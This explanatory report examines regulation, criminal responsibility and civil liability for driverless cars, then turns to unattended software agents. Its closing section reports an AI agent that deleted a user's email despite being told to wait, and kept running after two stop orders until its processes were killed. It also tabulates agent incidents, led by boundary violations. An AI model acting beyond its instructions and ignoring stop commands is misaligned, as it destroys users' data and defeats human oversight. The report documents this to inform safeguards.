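Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the November incidents and the wider suspension. Waymo said nobody was hurt on Route 101 and the episodes were largely isolated. The DMV disagreed, citing "recurring incursions" that earlier measures had not prevented, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

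KQED reported that the order covers testing as well as passenger service. But *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, so the order probably applies only to driverless trips.

The graduated powers worked fairly well here. Within a week, the DMV restricted the dangerous part of the service while rides on city streets continued. Under the old rules, it would have had to stop the whole service or negotiate. But road workers had faced the same danger in May, and the earlier measures did not protect them in November. The restriction has no end date, and Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles on freeways before the DMV lifts it.

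### Texas, San Francisco and Britain

Texas uses both permits and ordinary traffic tickets. Since late May 2026, companies have needed state authorization to run driverless vehicles commercially, and the state can suspend, revoke or restrict that authorization. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked the new requirements to emergency responders being blocked, but the legislature passed the underlying law in 2025, before a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on Nueces Street in Austin.

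An ordinary traffic fine means little to a company with thousands of cars, but a Texas ticket creates a record in a court rather than in the company's files. The company can contest the ticket and the officer has to support the accusation, safeguards that California's notice does not provide.

In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney was drafting legislation for Supervisor Connie Chan that would charge companies a "cost recovery fee" when their autonomous cars impede an emergency response or cause a false emergency report. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) describes the fee as a fine in its headline, but a cost recovery fee normally repays the city's expenses and does not punish. Rerouting a fire engine might add little to those expenses, even if the delay seriously harmed a patient. The state penalty for prolonged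 obstructions under SB 1246, which starts in 2028, is better suited to deterrence.

The fire department had 31 internal reports on autonomous vehicles by then. Its spokesperson, Mariano Elias, said fire engines had ended up "nose to nose" with Waymo cars that stopped in response to the siren. Such reports would help the city justify a fee, provided they record how much time each crew lost.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to accept responsibility for how a vehicle drives itself before the government authorizes the vehicle to do so. The Act calls this company the authorized self-driving entity. If the vehicle breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the company, order it to correct the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorization.

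The Act also protects the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge. This person is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. The immunity ends if they fail to take over after the vehicle has given proper warning.

The British approach is clearer than California's because the company accepts its role before anything goes wrong. British law also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, with a more serious offense if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The system has little record so far, and the government planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

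### Federal recalls and the July letter

The US government does not approve a driving system before a company puts it on the road. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, can investigate a suspected defect afterwards and order a recall if the defect poses an unreasonable risk. Most companies recall vehicles before NHTSA orders them to. Once a company decides that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to tell NHTSA.

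A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, so the cars may barely leave service. The recall is a legal duty to fix the defect, not a traffic penalty. NHTSA can check whether the fix is adequate, but it cannot ticket a car for blocking an ambulance.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus as children got off. Austin's school district had also recorded about 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo updated its software in November and in December filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles.

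The district recorded more violations after the update, including the pass in which a remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. The software update may have reduced violations, but it could not ensure that remote assistants gave correct information.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, addressed the blocking of emergency responders less formally, in a letter to companies on July 8, 2026. He described cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked crews or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare edge cases. Companies had until the end of the month to explain how they would fix the problem.

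The wording matters because a company can dismiss an edge case more easily than a general fault in its system. But the letter was not a formal finding of a defect. Axios reported in mid-July that NHTSA had not opened an investigation and that it was unclear how the agency would punish companies. Morrison noted that human drivers who impede emergency crews can face fines and even jail.

Two developments followed, although it is unclear whether the letter caused either:

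- Later in July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, the bill that would require a hotline nationwide. Waymo supported it, and officials said that the company already carried out many of its measures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Mullin had earlier proposed making companies report sudden stops and blocked responders.
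- On November 30, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

The freeway recall was Waymo's second for similar behavior in six months, so a recall alone does not guarantee a lasting fix. California can add pressure because a company must send the DMV its defect report on the day it files with NHTSA, and the DMV may immediately suspend the vehicles under an open recall. A suspension could stop the entire service if the defect affects every car, so the DMV has good reason to use the narrower restrictions when they are enough.

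### The death in Tempe

Unlike recalls and restrictions, which aim to prevent further incidents, criminal law punishes people and companies for past ones. The best-known criminal case in automated driving involved a car with someone in the driver's seat.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

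The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed its response for a second because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

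The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and too little protection against the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

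The criminal outcomes were much more one-sided:

- Uber. In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She asked for more investigation of what the driver could have seen.
- Vasquez. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

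Polk's short letter did not explain the decision in detail, so it is a weak guide to how another prosecutor would treat another company. Prosecuting a company for a death is difficult because many employees may have made the relevant decisions without any one of them being grossly careless. In Tempe, one person had a specific duty to watch the road, and a camera recorded her looking away.

A robotaxi with an empty seat has no safety driver like Vasquez to charge, so prosecutors would have to look at engineers, managers, remote staff or the company itself. The Cruise case suggests that they may find it easier to prove that a company lied about a crash than that it committed a crime by causing one. Britain's offense of withholding safety information lets prosecutors charge a company for concealment, but it does not help if the company was reckless and told the truth.

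### Moral crumple zones and remote assistants

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) described a related danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person with limited control over an automated system becomes a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle an unfamiliar emergency.

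Vasquez fits this description only partly. She could have braked, and investigators found she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it while she checked work messages. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, and Uber chose the machine and the conditions in which she monitored it. She was partly responsible, but the criminal case did not address Uber's share of the responsibility.

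Remote assistants could become a moral crumple zone more easily than safety drivers, because they usually have less control. An assistant sees a scene through cameras, answers a question generated by the software, and moves on to another car. The company decides how many assistants to employ, what they see, and whether a wrong answer can send the car past a school bus.

In the January 2026 school bus case, human error was only part of the cause, because Waymo had built a system in which one wrong answer could lead a car past an extended stop sign.

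Prosecutors seem unlikely to charge an assistant for an honest mistake. Negligent homicide generally requires a gross departure from reasonable care, and a wrong judgment based on a few seconds of video would rarely qualify. The assistant is more likely to be dismissed or blamed in an investigation report. German law may expose individuals more because it gives technical supervisors personal duties.

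Investigators can reduce the risk of unfair blame by recording the assistant's working conditions along with the mistake. They should establish what was on the screen, how the software worded the question, how much time the assistant had and how many other requests were waiting. They should also check whether other assistants had made the same mistake, because a repeated error suggests that the design of the job is at fault.

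### Is anyone to blame?

Sometimes an investigation might find no one who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn make this possible. His argument has four steps:

1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control over it.
2. A learning machine's behavior depends partly on its experience, so its makers and operators cannot fully predict or control it.
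3. They are therefore not responsible for some of the harm it causes.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either, so nobody is.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

The second step applies less to robotaxis than to a machine that keeps learning in use, because companies generally train and test each version of the software before releasing it. Even so, nobody can predict how a complex system will respond to every street scene.

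The best reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without predicting exactly how it will turn out. A man who fires a gun into the air does not know where the bullet will land, but he is still to blame if it hits someone. Uber did not need to foresee Herzberg's death to know that pedestrians cross roads outside crosswalks. After May 2026, Waymo knew that its cars could enter construction zones. In such cases, the company's knowledge and choices leave little or no gap in responsibility.

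This reply is weaker if a company tested carefully, supervised the system and fixed every fault it could reasonably have found, because unexpected harm may then be nobody's fault. But blameless accidents also happen with ordinary machines, such as when a well-maintained brake fails. The gap is a special problem only if autonomous systems make such accidents much more common, or let companies pass off careless decisions as unpredictable behavior.

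Nyholm (2018) gave another reply in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. He argued that an automated car works under people who set its goals, monitor it and can change how it behaves, and that those people can be responsible for what they and the machine do together. This fits a robotaxi company, which can update or stop its fleet, but fits less well when nobody supervises the machine any longer.

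*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility: deserving blame, having to explain what happened, answering to the public, and having a duty to prevent harm. Authorities can assign the last three in advance, as Britain does when it makes a company answer for a vehicle's driving, but no statute can make a careful engineer deserve blame.

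Some people will still want someone punished. *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (Danaher, 2016) calls the lack of a suitable target a "retribution gap" and warns that it could lead people to look for scapegoats. A remote assistant whose voice is on a recording would be an easy scapegoat.

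## Dividing civil liability among owner, operator and manufacturer

A person injured by a robotaxi has to bring a civil claim and show that someone else is liable to recover medical bills, lost income and compensation for pain. Fines and recalls do not compensate the injured person.

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk at dusk, causing losses of $1 million. A leasing company owns the car, a fleet company operates it, and a technology company made its automated driving system.

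If an employee had been driving, the pedestrian could have collected from the employer by proving that the driver was careless. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, meaning that one party answers for another's fault. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026) describes the case of a 23-year-old woman who died on a Southern California highway where her Uber driver had pulled over. Uber argued that it was only a technology platform, but the arbitrator held it liable for the driver's negligence and awarded her parents $40 million.

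A robotaxi has no driver whose carelessness the company could be liable for, so an injured pedestrian must prove some other fault or rely on a rule that does not require fault. According to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), US federal guidance does not settle who is liable, so courts decide each case under general principles of tort or contract law.

| Claim | What the pedestrian must prove | Who holds the proof | Where the claim can fail |
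|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: poor maintenance | A reasonable company would have fixed a fault that contributed to the crash | Operator, in its service records | The brakes and sensors worked, but the software still drove on |
| Operator: poor remote support | An assistant gave careless advice, or the company employed too few | Operator, in its recordings and staffing records | The car never asked for help |
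| Operator: wrong place or conditions | The company knew, or should have known, that the system handled them badly | Operator and manufacturer, in test results and incident reports | The cars had driven there safely before |
| Manufacturer: defective design | The system was unreasonably dangerous and this caused the crash | Manufacturer | No expert can identify a change that would have prevented the crash |
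| Manufacturer: poor warnings | Better instructions would have prevented the injury | Manufacturer | Pedestrians never see the instructions |
| Owner | The owner was careless, or a law makes owners pay | Owner, in leases and maintenance contracts | The law applies only when a person drives negligently |
| Insurer | The policy covers a party that is liable | Insurer | Nobody has established that party's liability |

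### Looking for a careless decision

A negligence claim usually requires that the victim suffered harm, the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, and the breach caused the harm. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) applies these four elements to automated vehicles.

Breach is the difficult element here. A person who drives through a crosswalk without looking commits the breach by driving that way. But when software does the same thing, no employee made a decision at that moment, so the pedestrian's lawyer has to look for an earlier decision.

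An injured person has the clearest claim when remote support staff make a mistake, because a company is normally liable for its employees' negligence. In the Austin school bus case, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information. If a child had been hurt, the family could have pointed to that one person's mistake. The company might reply that a reasonable assistant would have made the same mistake after seeing only a few seconds of video. The family could then argue that the company had designed the job badly.

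A claim that a company was negligent in choosing where its cars operate depends on what the company knew. Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in May 2026, so a road worker injured in a similar incident that November would have had a stronger negligence claim than one injured in May.

*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) summarizes the legal writer Gerstner's view that a software vendor clearly owes its customers a duty of care, but that it is difficult to say how careful the vendor must be. She lists several possible breaches, including errors that the developer could have detected and knowledge that it failed to keep up to date. The evidence for either is mostly in the developer's own testing records.

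### Proving a defect

A product liability claim concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) points out that the degree of fault required varies, although people often call such claims strict liability, meaning liability without fault. Some American courts ask whether a design was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh the design's risks against its benefits and look for a reasonable alternative design, which brings the claim close to negligence.

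Some software decisions fit this approach well. Uber had programmed its test car in Tempe to wait one second before responding to an emergency. An engineer could identify that delay, propose a shorter one and estimate whether it would have saved Elaine Herzberg.

A mistake by a machine-learning model is harder to challenge. Suppose the taxi's software saw the pedestrian but predicted that she would wait at the curb. The error may not come from any single line of code. An expert might have to rerun the software on the recorded sensor data and show that a different version would have stopped without causing other crashes. The manufacturer controls the software, the training data and probably the only suitable simulator.

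This work may be worth paying for in a $1 million case, but a pedestrian with a broken wrist and $20,000 in losses could spend more on experts than the claim is worth.

### The owner, the insurer and state law

In the United States, owning a car does not usually make someone liable for every crash it causes. Some states make an owner pay when a person who borrowed the car drives it negligently, but those laws were written for human drivers. A 2005 federal law, the Graves Amendment, gives the leasing company further protection by generally blocking claims against rental and leasing businesses that rest only on their ownership of the vehicle. The pedestrian would have to prove that the leasing company was itself careless, perhaps by failing to pass on a recall notice.

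State laws on driverless cars that decide who answers for a traffic violation give courts limited help in dividing civil liability. Florida treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while it is engaged, and North Carolina sends traffic citations to the registered owner. A driving system has no money, so a court applying a law that calls it the operator must still decide which company compensates an injured pedestrian. A citation for running a red light could help prove negligence, but the party that receives it is not necessarily the one at fault.

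An American liability insurer normally pays because its customer is liable, so insurance does not replace claims against the owner, operator or manufacturer. It does make a successful claimant more likely to be paid, as does California's requirement that manufacturers prove they can pay judgments.

### The Benavides verdict and the settlements

The best-known American verdict against the maker of an automated system involved a human driver, so it is only a partial guide to robotaxi cases. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while reaching for a phone he had dropped, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car, which had Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance system, Autopilot, hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were both standing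 beside the SUV.

In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are Tesla's share, so the jury must have put the total losses at about $129 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

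Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On July 9, several groups filed briefs supporting the company:

- The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argued that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible and that the jury had found the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).
- A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.
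- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Tesla could still deserve punishment even though McGee bore more of the blame, because a company can cause a third of the harm and still behave very badly. The argument that the punitive award is disproportionate is more promising. The award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, and the states' proposed limit would cut it to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

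If the Tesla had been a robotaxi, the jury could not have assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to a distracted driver. But the plaintiffs would also have lost some of their evidence. They used Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, which mattered because a driver might have relied on them, and a robotaxi has no driver to do so.

Other well-known cases ended in settlements, which compensate the victims but create no precedent:

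- Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death in 2018.
- General Motors settled that year with Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had alleged that one of Cruise's test cars itself drove negligently.
- Cruise settled with the pedestrian it dragged in San Francisco, for between $8 million and $12 million according to press reports in 2024.
- Tesla settled a suit over a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2023 that involved its Full Self-Driving system, as reported by Chen (2026), in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*.

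Companies have good reasons to settle when the video is disturbing and a trial would expose their engineering decisions. As a result, American courts have had few chances to decide how negligence or product liability applies to an empty car.

### Dividing a $1 million award

Suppose the pedestrian in the crosswalk wins $1 million in court. The court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the manufacturer for the software, 30% to the operator for poor remote support, and 10% to the leasing company for failing to pass on the recall notice. If all three can pay, she receives $600,000 from the manufacturer, $300,000 from the operator and $100,000 from the leasing company.

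If the owner, operator or manufacturer is insolvent, how much the injured person can recover depends on the liability rule. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the full amount from any defendant, and a defendant that pays can then seek contribution from the others.

Many states use a rule in between. Texas makes a defendant liable for the full amount only if it is more than 50% responsible. California generally applies joint liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, and several liability to pain and suffering. The table assumes that $600,000 of her losses are economic and ignores the states' exceptions.

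| Insolvent party | Several liability (Florida) | Joint and several | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (60%) | $400,000 | $1 million | $400,000 | $760,000 |
| Operator (30%) | $700,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $880,000 |
| Leasing company (10%) | $900,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $960,000 |

In the Texas column, she recovers everything if the operator cannot pay, because the manufacturer is more than half responsible. If the manufacturer cannot pay, she loses $600,000, because neither of the others is more than half responsible.

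Joint liability protects the plaintiff at the expense of the solvent defendants. If the manufacturer is insolvent and the court divides the manufacturer's share between the other two in proportion to their fault, the operator pays $750,000 and the leasing company pays $250,000, each two and a half times its own share. The leasing company might reasonably object to paying a quarter of the award when it bore only a tenth of the fault.

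But someone has to bear the loss, and the pedestrian is the least able to guard against it because she could not check the manufacturer's finances beforehand. The companies chose to do business together, and each could have demanded proof of the others' insurance.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 gives victims a direct claim against the insurer for damage when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place. The liability provisions took effect on April 21, 2021, in England, Wales and Scotland.

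The pedestrian would not have to choose between the operator and the manufacturer. After paying her, the insurer could pursue whoever was responsible, and it has more money for experts and more experience with such disputes than she does. An insurer with claims from many crashes may also notice a defect that a single victim would miss.

Lawyers differ on what the injured pedestrian must prove. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* says that a claimant must prove only that the automated vehicle "was at fault". Goudkamp, in a chapter on the Act, describes the insurer's liability as strict. The Act refers to an accident "caused by" the vehicle, which supports Goudkamp's reading, but causation could still be disputed. If the taxi stopped suddenly and a van swerved around it into the pedestrian, she would have to show that the taxi caused the accident.

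Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer generally cannot limit its liability in the policy, and its duty to compensate an injured pedestrian does not release anyone else from liability. The pedestrian would receive less if she had contributed to the accident by stepping out carelessly. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable to regulators for how a vehicle drives and sets penalties, but it leaves this route to compensation in place.

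Under the British system, someone injured by a human driver must usually prove negligence, but someone with the same injury from an automated car need not. This unequal treatment is easier to defend on the ground that fault is hard to prove when a car drives itself than on the ground that automated cars are more dangerous.

### Germany: the keeper pays

German law made a vehicle's keeper liable without fault before driverless cars existed. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle for its own purposes, usually the registered holder. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must compensate people injured by the vehicle's operation even if nobody drove carelessly, except in cases of force majeure. A driver is separately liable if at fault. Lawmakers kept this division when they changed the law for automated vehicles, according to the law firm Ashurst.

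In the hypothetical case, the pedestrian would claim against the fleet company as keeper. She would have to show that its car injured her while in operation but would not need to examine the software. The statute caps the total, though Gleiss Lutz's *New legal rules automated driving* notes that the 2017 reform doubled the maximum amounts for automated driving. Keepers of autonomous vehicles must also insure the vehicle's technical supervisor, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

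This protects victims well but may leave the cost with the wrong party. *Reasonable, adequate and efficient allocation of liability costs for automated vehicles*, by Pütz, Murphy and colleagues, identifies several barriers to shifting the cost from the owner to the manufacturer. That shift depends largely on subrogation, in which an insurer that has paid a victim takes over the victim's claim against someone else. If insurers cannot prove a defect, or don't think the effort worthwhile, fleet companies and car owners will pay for the manufacturer's mistakes through their premiums.

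### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes those claims against manufacturers easier. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. A correction in the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union (2026), the German edition of the EU's official journal, changed the start date from December 10. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, although a later software update that substantially modifies a car can make it count as a new product.

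The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs in the car or in the cloud, and its developer as a manufacturer. It also covers products that a company makes for its own use and puts into commercial service, so robotaxi companies can't avoid liability by keeping their cars instead of selling them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or authorized representative.

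A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any recall and the product's ability to learn after it enters service, though a recall does not by itself create a presumption of a defect. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harmful behavior. This answers much of the worry about a responsibility gap in compensation, because the manufacturer may have to pay even if nobody deserves moral blame.

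The pedestrian would still have to prove her damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive helps her at several points:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. It does the same if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
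3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of that defect.
4. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A car that drives into a clearly visible person in a crosswalk might also qualify, but a court could hesitate if she had stepped out suddenly. In that case, she would probably rely on the fourth step. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of complexity and says that a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult.

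It is less clear whether the directive covers remote support. It covers a "related service", meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer controls it. A remote-assistance link could fit that definition, but the directive does not cover services as such, and courts will have to decide whether a remote assistant's bad advice makes the car defective. A car could also be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection.

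Manufacturers can defend themselves by proving that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) found that Sweden and Germany planned to keep this defense but that Finland's draft law left it out. Identical crashes in Stockholm and Helsinki might therefore have different results. By August 2026, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their national laws. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

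The directive also changes the division of the $1 million. Companies liable under it are jointly liable to the victim, and another party's conduct does not reduce what they owe. The manufacturer would owe the pedestrian the full $1 million even if the operator's remote staff were 30% to blame. Under the same rule, the conduct of the hit-and-run driver who threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car would not reduce Cruise's liability for harm that a defect in its car also caused. If the liable companies are insolvent, EU countries may, but need not, compensate the victim through a special scheme.

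Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, so a fire department could not use it to recover the cost of a damaged hose. A patient could claim for an injury if a robotaxi delayed their ambulance, but would have to show that the delay made the injury worse.

The directive may help most when combined with national rules, because it allows a party that has taken over the victim's rights to bring the claim. A German insurer could pay the pedestrian quickly under the keeper's policy, then use the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions against the manufacturer. That would address part of the problem Pütz and colleagues identified.

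### Judging the driving or the product

One proposal is to ask whether a careful human driver would have avoided the crash, instead of searching the software for a mistake. *Mind the Gaps* supports this kind of comparison. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field, describes a version in which US federal law would place explicit duties of care on "computer drivers" and make the manufacturer responsible for any breach.

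The Cruise crash shows how the test would work. Given Exponent's findings, Cruise would not be liable for the first impact, which a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided either. It would be liable for the injuries from the dragging, because an attentive human would have kept the car stopped. A jury could reach both conclusions from the video and the timing, without learning why the software misclassified the collision.

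The human standard may be too lenient. A car with laser sensors can detect a person when it is too dark for a human to see, and its manufacturer should not escape liability because a human driver would have seen nothing. The test also makes manufacturers pay for unusual mistakes even if their cars crash less often overall. They might object that this is too harsh, but human drivers are treated the same way. A taxi driver with 20 years of safe driving still has to pay for running a red light.

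A second proposal would make the manufacturer strictly responsible for the crashes its system causes. The pedestrian would not need to prove a defect or careless driving, and the cost would fall on the company best able to improve the software. There are three main objections:

- Cost and innovation. The review warns that rules which manufacturers consider too threatening could restrict the sale of automated vehicles. One author it cites would limit manufacturers' liability if they took reasonable measures to control risk.
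- Incentives. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* notes that safety often depends on the care of everyone involved. Other road users might take less care if the manufacturer always paid.
- Causation. A manufacturer should not pay every time a speeding driver runs into a stationary robotaxi.

The objection about cost is weaker for a safe fleet. If its cars cause 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, it could pay five times as much per crash and still have the same cost per mile. Large punitive awards like the one in Benavides could push the cost above that level. Reducing compensation for careless victims would largely solve the incentive problem. Causation is the hardest objection to answer, because a court may have to ask what a careful driver would have done before it can say which vehicle caused the crash.

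Another proposal would make the owner strictly liable once the technology becomes very reliable. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) objects that victims could wait many years for compensation. The proposal also gives the manufacturer less reason to correct a defect that an ordinary owner can't detect.

The British and German approaches suggest a practical compromise. The victim gets paid without having to prove fault, and the businesses and insurers argue about the software afterwards. The technical questions remain as hard as before, but they fall to parties who can afford the experts.

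### When an ordinary person owns the car

Owners of private driverless cars would regain some of their traditional responsibility. Suppose a woman ignores a safety update for three weeks, then sends her empty car to collect a package, and it hits a pedestrian. Unlike a robotaxi passenger, she is the principal, because she gave the car its task and could have kept it at home.

In the United States, the pedestrian could argue that the owner was negligent in ignoring the update and that the manufacturer was negligent in letting the car drive without it. A court might award $1 million and find the manufacturer 60% responsible, the owner 30%, and a repair shop that misaligned a sensor 10%. If the owner has no savings and only a $30,000 policy, the minimum in California for one injured person, most of her $300,000 share would be uncollectible. Under several liability, the pedestrian would then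 receive $730,000.

The European systems would reach the owner in different ways:

- In Britain, her insurer would pay the pedestrian and might recover the money from her if she knew that the update was critical to safety. If she had been inside and suffered an injury, her own claim could shrink or fail, although other victims would keep theirs, as Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* explains.
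- In Germany, she would be the keeper and therefore liable even if she had installed every update. Her compulsory insurance would normally pay.
- Under the EU directive, a manufacturer is not liable for a missing security update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. The pedestrian could still argue that a safe car would have refused to drive itself without the update.

The manufacturer's servers may hold the only reliable record of when the update became available, how the warning was worded and whether the owner dismissed it. A manufacturer could avoid much of this dispute by designing the car to stay parked until it has installed a critical update.

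## Preparing a software agent to run unattended

An owner who sends out an empty self-driving car relies on safeguards that the manufacturer built and that states such as California require. A software agent comes with far fewer safeguards, so before leaving it unattended, its operator has to decide what it may do, who can stop it and what should happen if nobody answers.

### An inbox in February 2026

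Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran an agent called OpenClaw on her Mac mini. She was both its operator and principal. While it was archiving old email from other accounts, she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware, but the agent started deleting the mail.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's February 23 post, in which she wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." Her screenshot shows her asking what the agent was doing while it kept running commands. One command was to move everything older than February 15 to the trash, except messages on a keep list. She twice ordered the agent to stop, in different words, but the deletions ended only when she reached the computer and killed all its processes. Her message telling the agent she had done so appears in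 IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 200 emails were irreversibly deleted. Yue's screenshot leaves some doubt about "irreversibly", because mail services usually let people recover messages from the trash for a while. Her first-hand account of the failed attempt to stop the agent is much more reliable.

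Yue had tested the agent on a small inbox, where it worked well. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the program condenses the earlier part of a long conversation. Compaction can drop an instruction, so a short trial may not reveal how an agent will behave after hours of work.

Her rule and her stop orders reached the agent as chat messages, and nothing outside the model enforced them. An agent that suggests deletions without making them needs only read access. If the agent had been given a read-only credential, the mail service would have refused every deletion, whatever the model produced.

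### Twelve kinds of failure

Yue's case is one of 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues classified in November 2026. They took the incidents from two public databases and sorted them by what went wrong between the agent and the people who used or encountered it. A person took part in each step in the 453 low-autonomy incidents, while in the other 242, classed as high-autonomy, the agent led the work and people delegated, approved or watched.

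| Failure | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation: the agent went beyond the request | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance: users could not tell where information came from | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Undetected failure: nobody noticed an error before it had effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
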